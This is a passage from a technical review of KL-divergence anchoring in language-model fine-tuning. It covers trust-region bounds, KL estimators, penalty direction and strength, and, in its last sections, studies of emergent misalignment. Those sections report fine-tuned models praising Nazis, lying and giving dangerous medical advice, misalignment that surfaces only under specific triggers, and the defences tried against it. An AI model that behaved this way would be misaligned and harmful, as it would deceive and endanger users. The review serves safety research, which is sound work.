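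The average KL still limits how common a behaviour can be across all prompts. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the two-way inequality holds when p, q and the divergence are averaged over many pairs of distributions, here one pair per prompt. If the average reverse KL is 0.1 nats, a response with an average rate of 1 in 20,000 can rise to at most 2% overall. The concentrated change stays within that limit because a response that is certain on 1% of prompts has an overall rate of 1%.

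Spreading the change evenly across prompts would raise the overall failure rate further, but the harm would be quite different. Suppose the affected prompts are all the prompts in one language. A developer who tests on a representative mixture sees a failure rate of 1%, but people who write in that language see the failure every time. The measured divergence does not limit how much the model can change on prompts outside the anchor set.

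### What trust-region theory guarantees

Reinforcement learning has a well-known theory of small policy changes, and its guarantees may seem to offer more than these limits do. The theory began with the problem of using samples from the old model to predict whether a candidate update will earn more reward, since sampling from every candidate would be impractical.

The theory describes behaviour in terms of states and actions. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. The advantage A(s, a) is the reward expected after choosing action a in state s, minus the reward expected from that state under the old model's usual choices. If we knew how often the new model visits each state, the change in expected reward would be exactly the sum of its advantages over those visits. The old samples show only how often the *old* model visits each state,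 so the theory uses those frequencies instead:

L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) · Σ_a π_new(a | s) · A_old(s, a).

Here J is the true expected reward, ρ_old(s) is how often the old model visits state s, and L is the surrogate objective. L changes at the same rate as J for a very small update, and the theorems bound its error for larger updates.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first result of this kind. Their update doesn't replace the old policy π with a seemingly better policy π′, but follows π′ with a small probability α and π otherwise. They showed that

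J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) · ( 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits. The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The penalty contains ε, the largest expected advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in *any* state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough step always helps if 𝔸 is positive.

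The steps are tiny, though. If rewards are at most 1, γ is 0.99 and 𝔸 is 0.1, Kakade and Langford's recommended α is 0.00025, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125. They state that a two-state example attains the limit exactly, so it isn't merely cautious.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any new policy. Their method is usually known as TRPO, and PPO is its simplified successor. The guarantee is

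J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · max_s KL(old ‖ new at s), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The divergence is the maximum over all states, however seldom the old model visits them.

A small example shows why an average wouldn't work in its place. The old model opens its vitamin answer with an unusual phrase 0.1% of the time, and its answer is always right. The new model uses that opening 10% of the time, and 99% of those answers are wrong. Accuracy falls by 9.9 percentage points, but the surrogate predicts a fall of about 0.1 points because it still weights the unusual opening by its old frequency.

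The divergence between the old and new models is only about 0.1 nats when averaged over the old model's text. It is 4.6 nats in the state just after the unusual opening, but that state has a weight of one in a thousand in the average. Measuring the maximum divergence over states would have revealed the problem.

In their practical algorithm, Schulman and colleagues limited the average divergence instead of the maximum, because limiting it separately at every state is impractical. They call this a heuristic, but in their experiments on simulated robots and Atari games it performed about as well as limiting the maximum. They also note that the theoretical coefficient C would make steps very small. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.001 nats in even a single state carries a penalty of about 40.

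Later work did produce a guarantee based on the average. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived one, and Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed it further. They prove that if the average KL in one update is at most δ, performance can fall by no more than

√(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

The limit still depends on the worst case, because ε is again a maximum over all states. In the vitamin example, that maximum occurs in the state after the unusual opening. The limit also shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. With γ at 0.99, ε at 1 and δ at 0.01 nats, it allows a fall of 1,400, although discounted rewards of at most 1 per step can't add up to more than 100.

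Achiam and colleagues prove a matching limit for any secondary quantity a developer wants to keep low, such as how often a robot enters a forbidden area. The developer could apply it to collateral drift by counting harmful answers, but would have to specify beforehand what to count.

Work on language models still relies on the worst-case version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from it in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, which studies models that act over many steps, where one early wrong action can derail the task. When they pruned 20% of the channels in a trained agent's feed-forward layers, its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, nearly collapsed. They contrast this with single-turn tasks, where models largely tolerate such compression. They didn't report the KL divergence the pruning caused, so the result illustrates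 how errors build up but doesn't test the theorem.

### Responses of thousands of tokens

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what these guarantees amount to at the lengths language models now produce. They considered a response of 4,096 tokens with a total reward between 0 and 1, and assumed that the KL divergence at every token is at most 0.0001 nats. The classical limit on the surrogate's error is then

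T(T − 1) · δ = 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677,

where T is the number of tokens and δ the largest divergence at any token. An error limit of 1,677 on a reward that can't exceed 1 guarantees nothing.

The square of the length appears because the classical argument allows for the two models' texts drifting apart by a fixed amount at each token, then adds up the possible error at every later token. Li and colleagues found several tighter versions. One applies Pinsker's inequality to the accumulated KL, so the drift grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Another uses the total divergence of the response, which they set at 0.01 nats for the comparison.

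| Limit on the surrogate's error | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Pinsker on the accumulated KL | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Using the response's total KL (0.01 nats) | T | 8.2 |
| Same, but with total variation known directly | T | 4.1 |

The tightest of these limits is about 400 times tighter than the classical one, but it is still four times the maximum reward. The guarantees are therefore vacuous at these settings, although Li and colleagues describe them as non-vacuous. The second limit would fall below 1 only if the divergence at every token stayed under about 3 millionths of a nat.

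If every token's divergence is at most 0.0001 nats, the whole response's is at most 0.41 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to 45 percentage points. With a total of 0.01 nats, the limit is 7 points. The surrogate's error limit is much larger because predicting the new model's reward from the old model's samples is a harder problem. Its size doesn't mean that the model's behaviour may have changed beyond recognition. For collateral drift, the direct limit from Pinsker's inequality is more useful.

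Every limit in the table except the last depends on the largest KL at any single token, and the last depends on the largest total variation. Li and colleagues prove that no function of the response's total KL can limit the largest token-level KL. Suppose two models differ by 1 nat in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The largest divergence is 1 nat for any p, but the expected total is p nats, which can be arbitrarily small. The proof holds for any two models, so it applies whether KL is measured against an anchor's reference model or the previous training step.

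Their remedy, Trust Region Masking, discards a whole response from the update if any token's divergence exceeds a threshold. They tested it while training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics. Small numerical differences between the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model were destabilising the run, and ordinary PPO clipping made the instability worse. Training stayed stable when they discarded responses with any token above 0.05 nats, and also when they instead discarded responses with an average above 0.001 nats. When they doubled both thresholds, neither rule alone kept training stable, but using both together did.

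The threshold of 0.05 nats is 500 times the divergence in the worked example, so the theory can't explain why training stayed stable. The results also show that an average can be a useful safeguard in practice, even though it can't support the proof.

### Many small steps

A trust region restrains only one update at a time, so the total movement depends on whether the updates point in the same direction.

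Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the approximation that matters here. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, then for small changes

KL ≈ ½ · average of (r − 1)².

Doubling a small change therefore quadruples the divergence. Suppose each of 100 updates moves the model by 0.001 nats. If all the updates point in the same direction, the total change is 100 times as large as one step, and the divergence from the starting point is about 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats. If their directions are unrelated, most of the movement cancels and the divergence is about 0.1 nats. The approximation is only reliable for small changes, but 10 nats is exact in some cases, such as a normal distribution whose mean shifts while its variance stays fixed.

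A correction rewards the same behaviour at every update, so its updates are likely to push the model in at least partly the same direction. If a model agrees with the vitamin claim 99% of the time, about 60 updates of 0.001 nats each, all in the same direction, can lower that to 1%. The individual divergences add up to only 0.06 nats, but the final model is 4.5 nats from the original. In this example the change is the intended correction, but an unwanted trait that correlates with the reward can change in the same way without any single update looking unusual.

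In practice, the limit on each step isn't firm either. Cai and colleagues point out that PPO's clipping is based only on the token the model sampled, so it is a noisy proxy for the divergence over all tokens.

An anchor penalizes the total distance from the reference model. With 100 aligned updates, the first adds 0.001 nats of divergence and the hundredth adds 0.199, so the last step raises the penalty about 200 times as much as the first. A trust region treats the two steps as equal.

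## How do the penalty's direction, estimator and strength change the protection?

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over whole responses exactly, because the sum runs over every possible text. Training software instead estimates it from the responses the model generates. Depending on the estimation method, two runs with the same β can pull the model towards the reference with different force, and one method can push the model away from the reference.

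### Estimating the divergence from sampled tokens

For each token the model draws, the software computes the ratio r = π_ref(token) / π(token). John Schulman proposed the two usual estimators in 2020:

k1 = −ln r

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

Either estimator gives the reverse KL when summed over the tokens of a response and averaged over many responses from the new model. The extra r − 1 term in k3 averages to zero.

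In the first vitamin example, the reference agrees with the user 80% of the time and the new model 10%. If we treat the choice as a single token, k1 is −2.08 and k3 is 4.92 when the new model agrees. When it corrects the user, k1 is 1.50 and k3 is 0.73. Weighted by 10% and 90%, both average to 1.15 nats, the true KL divergence. Developers like k3 because it is never negative and is much less noisy when the two models are close. Here they are far apart, and k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

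### Why a correct estimate can train the model wrongly

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest. When the weights change, the average KL changes for two reasons: the estimate attached to each response changes, and so does the frequency of each response. The full gradient therefore has two terms:

∇KL = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇ln π(y | x),

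where k is the estimate for the whole response. Software often includes only one of them. If the developer subtracts the estimate from the reward, the algorithm treats it as a fixed score, which gives the term on the right. If the developer adds it to the loss, the software differentiates it directly, which gives the term on the left.

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, because raising the probability of some responses lowers that of others by the same total. It therefore adds only noise. Putting k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, which is that of reverse KL. With k3, neither placement is correct alone. In the loss, k3's average gradient is that of *forward* KL, measured token by token on the new model's text. In the reward, it is the reverse-KL gradient minus that forward-KL gradient.

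In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) derived these results and trained models with all four arrangements. The table shows their findings alongside the average pull in the vitamin example, calculated as the gradient with respect to the log-odds of agreeing.

| Estimator and placement | Pull in the vitamin example | Training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.32 towards the reference (correct) | Stable |
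| k1 in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.38 away from the reference | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | 0.70 towards the reference | Stable |

The direction in the third row is wrong because k3 gives an agreeing response a penalty of 4.92 and a correcting one only 0.73. Training therefore makes agreement even rarer, although the reference agrees 80% of the time.

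Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed at least partly. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. They compared the two stable arrangements, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training domain. At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher. Its average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6% in mathematics and 19% in science for Qwen, and 16% in mathematics and 4% in science for Llama.

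Nobody measured collateral drift in tone, honesty or refusals, so these figures are weak evidence about it. The comparison also used the same β for both arrangements but didn't match how strongly they pulled the model toward the reference. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both, so k3 may have scored lower partly because it pulled harder. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the model closer to the reference in forward KL, but they concluded that this didn't explain the difference in scores.

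Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss restores the full gradient for either estimator. In a shorter test with Qwen, k3 in both places did best on science, k1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and every arrangement with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss. Because k3 in the loss is the usual choice in GRPO, many GRPO runs that nominally use reverse KL train with something closer to forward KL.

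That substitution is weaker in practice, because k3 is calculated only from responses the new model generates. If agreement falls to 1%, one response in a hundred carries a ratio of 80 and supplies nearly all the pull back towards agreeing. If a behaviour becomes so rare that the run never samples it, nothing pulls the model back towards it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce this sampling noise by computing the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens at each position and sampling only from the rest.

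### Should a token pay for what follows it?

With k1 in the reward, the penalty on each token includes its own divergence and that of every later token, whereas a penalty in the loss includes only the token's own. Suppose the fine-tuned and reference models use an opening equally often but continue it very differently. The reward penalty makes that opening rarer, while the loss penalty acts only on the text that follows.

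Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, argue that the gradient should include the penalty on later tokens, which GRPO wrongly omits. Zhang and Ba agree that including it follows the stated objective more closely, but they found that it didn't help on long reasoning tasks with reliable rewards, and they recommend putting the penalty in the loss. Yao, Wang and colleagues report that models trained with their method solved more problems within 16 attempts in their main large-model test, and drifted less from the reference, than models trained with the usual loss penalty. Neither paper establishes which method better protects behaviour outside the training task.

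GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses, so a KL penalty placed in the reward changes the divisor and distorts the objective. Yao, Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding the penalty after the division. Shah and colleagues ran their main experiments with an algorithm without this division, so their support for k1 in the reward may not carry over to standard GRPO.

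### Forward or reverse?

According to a common rule of thumb, reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and lets a model settle on a few of the reference's habits, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and makes it keep them all. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that the rule comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated target. In reward training, the direction of the penalty changes the target as well. With forward KL, the ideal optimum is

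π*(y | x) = β · π_ref(y | x) / (Λ − r(x, y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards still keep their relative odds, exactly as under reverse KL.

In the vitamin example with β at 0.5, forward KL leaves 39.5% of responses warm, and reverse KL leaves 36.8%. Forward KL preserves more warmth only because it corrects less, since each percentage point of correction reduces warmth by the same amount with either penalty.

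Experiments give conflicting results on which KL direction trains better. An ablation in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found that forward KL gave steadier training but lower final performance, which the paper attributes to restricted exploration. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that forward KL performed clearly better because it penalizes the model only for abandoning plausible tokens. Neither comparison tests how well a frozen original is preserved, because the first measured divergence from the policy that had generated the samples and the second measured it from a modified copy of the current policy.

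The chat-training experiment in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* comes closer. Forward KL preserved more mathematical ability than reverse KL at all three model sizes. The experiment used stored responses from the reference model. Minimizing forward KL on such responses is the same as supervised fine-tuning on them, so this penalty is also a form of replay, the rehearsal of old behaviour during new training. Unlike k3 in the loss, this penalty can restore a response that the new model has stopped producing.

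### Does either direction preserve variety?

Models trained with RLVR often solve more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts, a sign that their responses have become less varied. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connects this loss of variety to the field's reliance on reverse KL and proposes other divergences.

GX-Chen and colleagues find that the penalty's direction matters less than the size of the reward gaps relative to β. In their example, two responses are equally likely under the reference, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β is 0.001. Under reverse KL, the ideal model makes the better response about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The forward-KL formula gives a ratio of 200, so the model still produces the better response 99.5% of the time. The table applies both formulas to a reference that splits its probability evenly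 between two responses.

| Reward gap ÷ β | Share of the lower-scoring response, reverse KL | Same, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.5% |

Forward KL slows the loss considerably but doesn't prevent it. In corrective fine-tuning, the reward gap that matters may have nothing to do with the fault being corrected. Suppose a learned reward scores warm corrections just 0.05 higher than curt ones, and β is 0.01. Under reverse KL, the share of corrections that are warm then rises from one third to nearly 99%.

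Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for strategies, meaning groups of responses that training strengthens or weakens together. With a fixed KL penalty, or one based on the related Jensen-Shannon divergence, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In their experiments on AIME26, a set of competition problems, the accuracy of every baseline eventually fell abruptly, including GRPO with a KL penalty. Qwen3-4B scored 43.3% with or without the penalty.

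Variety can also shrink when rewards are equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple model that chooses directly among outcomes, with no KL penalty. The log of the ratio between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If the model gives curt corrections 40% of the time, warm corrections 20%, and gives in otherwise, both kinds of correction have an advantage of 0.4. But the curt ones have an update signal of 0.16 and the warm ones 0.08, so curtness gains ground simply because it started ahead. An anchor opposes this movement, since its ideal optimum keeps the two in their old proportions. Sinha and colleagues object that it does so only if the developer tunes it carefully.

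A model's structure can force a choice between variety and correction. In Dymetman's three-token example, where small values of β led to collapse, the restricted model could have stayed much closer to the reference's mix of valid sequences. But the version that best matched that mix by forward KL produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, up from 35% before training.

The proposed remedies change the reward or add a separate penalty:

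- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that are rare under the reference, by β times the log of how much rarer they are than a common good response. All good responses then become equally likely in the ideal optimum. The method improved quality and diversity with both directions of KL.
- Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by how often it appears in the current group. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good peaks, GRPO settled on one peak, while their method found them all.
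- Huang and colleagues prompt the model to try four different solution methods per problem, and penalize any method whose probability grows faster than the others' relative to the frozen reference. Qwen3-4B then reached 56.7% on AIME26.

A correction should keep the model's old habits in their old proportions, so more variety isn't always better protection. The first two remedies discard those proportions. Under them, a strange but acceptable phrasing that the reference used once in a thousand answers could become as common as its usual one. The penalty used by Huang and colleagues fits the purpose better because it is lowest when all strategies have grown by the same factor, which leaves their relative odds unchanged.

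### Moving the reference

A fixed reference makes further movement increasingly expensive, which can hold back learning. Some developers therefore update the reference during training. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the model's weights:

new reference weights = η · old reference weights + (1 − η) · current weights,

with η slightly below 1. To see what this permits, suppose the reward pushes steadily in one direction. Their equations for the gap between model and reference imply that the gap settles at a constant size, with the reference about 1/(1 − η) steps behind. The model keeps moving at a fraction

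(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

of its unpenalized speed, where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights in that direction. If η is 1, the reference is fixed and the speed falls to zero. If η is 0.99 and αβλ is 0.01, the model moves at half speed for as long as training lasts. After 1,000 steps, the penalty reflects only about the last 100. Because KL grows roughly with the square of distance, it registers about 1% of the model's divergence from the original.

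An EMA reference can therefore slow collateral drift but can't cap it. Zhang and Ba report gains on the trained tasks. With their method, a 1.5B-parameter model scored 53.9% on the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. The gain came from the EMA reference and their new estimator together, and it doesn't measure changes in behaviour outside those tasks.

Other developers periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current model. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with reference updates that gained up to 6 percentage points over a strong baseline on competition mathematics, but this method, again, included other changes.

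At the reverse-KL optimum, each stage multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), so n ideal stages with resets between them have the same result as one stage with β divided by n. In the vitamin example with β at 0.5, the first stage raises corrections to 91.7% and the second to 98.8%. The second stage's penalty measures only 0.05 nats of divergence, but the model is now 0.45 nats from the original and warm responses have fallen to 33.8%.

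Small reward gaps accumulate in the same way. With β at 0.5, a gap of 0.05 changes the odds between two styles by about 10% in one stage and by a factor of 148 over 50 stages. After each reset, the penalty also helps preserve any unwanted behaviour the model has already picked up. As a compromise, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* penalizes divergence from both the reference model and the recent policy. A developer who resets the reference can also keep the original and measure the total divergence from it.

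### Why one β gives different protection

β has meaning only in relation to the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal optimum as halving β, so a value tuned for one reward model may be far too weak for another.

How far a correction must move the model from the reference also depends on the reference's success rate. Reaching a 90% success rate takes at least 0.37 nats of reverse KL from a starting rate of 50%, but 1.76 nats from 10%. A reference that already succeeds 90% of the time needs no change, which corresponds to an infinite β. To set β for a target success rate, as Dymetman suggests, a developer can first estimate the starting rate from a batch of the reference's responses.

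Response length affects the penalty's strength when each response gets a single reward but the KL is summed over tokens. With β at 0.1, an average drift of 0.001 nats per token subtracts 0.05 from the reward for a 500-token answer and 0.5 for a 5,000-token answer. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the shorter answer loses 5% of it and the longer one loses half. Some software may instead subtract the average KL per token, which makes the penalty 0.0001 for both answers. That is 500 times weaker for the shorter answer and 5,000 times weaker for the longer one. Readers can't tell from β alone which version a run used.

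GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Yao, Wang and colleagues show that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, GRPO effectively maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p. This multiplies the reward gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% or 99% of the time. The KL penalty is not multiplied, so it is weakest relative to the reward on prompts where the model nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

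In the vitamin example, under the plain objective with β at 0.5, the model still gives in 8.3% of the time. With GRPO's objective and the same β, the ideal model never gives in, but only a third of its responses are warm. Real runs may not get this far, because the reward produces no update when every response in a group is correct.

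## Does an anchor stop narrow training from changing behaviour elsewhere?

A KL penalty directly constrains the model only on the anchor prompts, but a developer making a correction cares about every other request the model might receive. Much of the evidence on whether the penalty also affects behaviour on those requests comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

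### Why emergent misalignment is a hard test

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues produced the effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*).

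This is a severe test of containment because the unwanted behaviour goes well beyond anything in the training examples and appears on subjects they never mention. It is also easy to detect, since the original models hardly ever behave this way.

However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A low rate of misalignment in an anchored run is therefore little evidence that the anchor prevented it, unless there is an unanchored run of the same model on the same data for comparison.

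Most of these studies also teach the model something harmful, whereas a correction removes a fault, so applying their results to corrections is an inference. Training on bad advice may strengthen a general notion of villainy that training in honesty would not affect. But some results come from training that is closer to an ordinary correction. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, produced the effect by making a model unlearn refusals in a narrow area, which resembles a targeted edit. And when Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on sound code, its rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from 0.08% to 1.34%, about a third of the rate after training on insecure code.

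### Anchoring on the training data

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in programming, law, medicine and security. Each run used 5,400 examples and trained only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the frozen model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers to eight open-ended general questions, each in three formats, and to 30 held-out questions from the training field. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

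An ideal safeguard here would remove the misalignment elsewhere and leave the trained behaviour alone, even if it is bad. The penalty applied only to the training examples, so it worked directly against the bad advice the model was being trained to give.

Each cell of the table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, followed by the share in the training field.

| β | Medicine | Programming | Law |
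|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.75% / 51.73% | 4.01% / 51.60% | 25.29% / 22.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% / 53.43% | 1.08% / 52.50% | 23.50% / 22.10% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% / 52.53% | 0.54% / 50.23% | 18.38% / 19.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% / 35.77% | 0.38% / 25.69% | 2.96% / 9.20% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% / 6.60% | 0.04% / 7.46% | 0.04% / 0.63% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% / 0.79% | 0.04% / 5.68% | 0.17% / 0.07% |

A weak penalty, with a β of 0.03, cut general misalignment by 87% in the programming runs and by about half in the medical ones, while hardly changing the trained behaviour. Removing most of the misalignment in the medical runs took a stronger penalty, which also suppressed what the model was supposed to learn. Kaczér and colleagues settled on a β of 0.1, which cut general misalignment on medical data by more than 90%, from 19.75% to 1.58%, but also lowered the trained behaviour from 51.73% to 35.77%. With Qwen2.5-32B,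 the same β reduced general misalignment from 35.42% to 2.50% and bad medical advice from 64.33% to 37.67%.

The penalty held training back more than the fall in bad advice suggests. It cut the share of the 7B model's medical answers that were incoherent from 32% to less than 4%, and raised the share that were neither misaligned nor incoherent from 16% to 61%. If the penalty held back corrective training in the same way, the model would still show the old fault on many prompts.

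Nearly all these figures come from single runs. For legal data at a β of 0.1, two results for general misalignment were 2.21% and 2.96%, which gives a rough idea of the noise. Differences of that size are negligible compared with a fall from 25%.

### What the penalty kept the model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tested whether the penalty interferes with harmless training. They invented arithmetic exercises in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, + and × are swapped, so 4 + 2 is 8. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on this version from 0% to 30%, but with a β of 0.1 accuracy stayed at 0%. The penalty also prevented learning in two versions with more elaborate redefinitions, but it did no harm when the symbols kept their usual meanings.

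The result was very different for questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model had no exact matches. Plain fine-tuning raised the exact-match rate to 41.60%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 44.55%.

The difference may be that redefining arithmetic requires training to displace the original model's strong prediction about what 4 + 2 means, whereas the model probably has no comparably strong predictions in Faroese. If so, a correction that reverses a strong habit would resemble the redefined arithmetic. The vitamin example should be easier, because the reference model already corrects the user some of the time.

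Still, the complete failure in arithmetic is surprising. Suppose the reference model gives the new answer a probability of one in a thousand, and the software averages the training loss and the penalty over tokens in the same way. With a β of 0.1, the ideal trade-off between the two would raise that probability above 90%, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. The failure may therefore reflect how the software scaled the two terms, or the short training run. The experiment doesn't show that every anchor strong enough to contain misalignment would block such learning.

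In reinforcement learning, accuracy was only slightly lower with the penalty at the same β. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66% without a penalty and to 87.66% with one. These are averages over three runs on 100 test problems, so the 3-point gap could be chance. With a β of 0.3, accuracy rose only to 78.3%, and with a β of 1 it fell to 61.3%, lower than before training.

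### Other defences on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared the anchor with several rivals:

- **Interleaving** adds ordinary chat examples to the training data, here amounting to 5% of it. A refined version selects examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.
- **Persona vectors** represent an "evil" character as a direction in the model's internal activity. Developers add that direction during training, so that the weights have less need to move towards it, and remove it afterwards.
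- **Inoculation prompting** puts an instruction to be evil in the training prompts, so that the model can attribute the bad examples to the instruction.

The table gives their results for medical data on the 7B model.

| Defence | Misaligned, general | Incoherent, general | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 11.21% | 51.73% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 0.54% | 35.77% |
| Random interleaving | 4.42% | 13.33% | 52.00% |
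| Selected interleaving | 1.48% | 10.62% | 52.35% |
| Persona vector | 0.17% | 1.88% | 29.67% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 4.75% | 52.47% |

Selected interleaving limited the misalignment about as well as the KL penalty did, left the trained behaviour intact, and let the model learn the redefined arithmetic. Kaczér and colleagues recommend it for these reasons, although it produced many more incoherent answers. The persona vector worked better against general misalignment but suppressed more of the bad advice. Depending on its strength, it left GSM8K accuracy at 66% or lowered it to 38%.

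These comparisons may make the rival methods look better than they are. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. The misalignment now depended on cues that resembled the training data. In another experiment, a model trained on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes misbehaved only when the conversation touched on fish or the sea.

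Inoculation prompting left similar triggers, including prompts that resembled the inoculation in form but had the opposite meaning. Ordinary chat training after the harmful training didn't reliably remove the problem either, even with 10,000 examples. Wang and colleagues had found that a few hundred benign examples were enough to restore alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* also initially found rapid recovery, but attributed most of it to a difference in response length between the good and bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested these three interventions and not KL penalties, but an anchored model might hide misalignment in the same way.

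### Anchoring on other subjects

Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted a model that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally otherwise, so they applied the penalty outside medicine. Without a penalty, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 bad medical answers gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

GPT-4o wrote the anchor set by turning each medical question, with its good and bad answers, into a close parallel in another field, such as finance. Training then minimised the usual loss on the bad medical answers together with the KL divergence from the original model on the good and bad answers in the other fields. The anchor set includes bad answers because broad misalignment would make them more likely, and the KL penalty opposes that increase.

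The best resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty didn't weaken the trained behaviour in this case because it never applied to medical answers. The most effective coefficient for one type of fine-tune was 1,000,000, whereas in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a β of 1 on the training data nearly erased the bad medical advice. The two numbers may be on different scales, but the contrast fits the difference in anchor prompts, since a penalty on other subjects can be very strong without preventing the intended change.

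Simply mixing in good advice from other fields worked much worse. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had to dilute the bad advice about twelvefold to eliminate the broad misalignment, and at that dilution the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

With weaker penalties, some models gave no misaligned answers in testing until the researchers multiplied the fine-tuned weights by a larger factor, and then broad misalignment appeared. Training had apparently produced the general change, but the penalty had kept it too small to show. Models trained with stronger penalties stayed narrow under the same scaling, and the researchers went on to study those.

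### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned only on medicine can learn to behave badly on other subjects too. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad versions of the same fine-tune to find out why training favours the broad one. They did this with a single steering vector, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, and with two adapters of different sizes.

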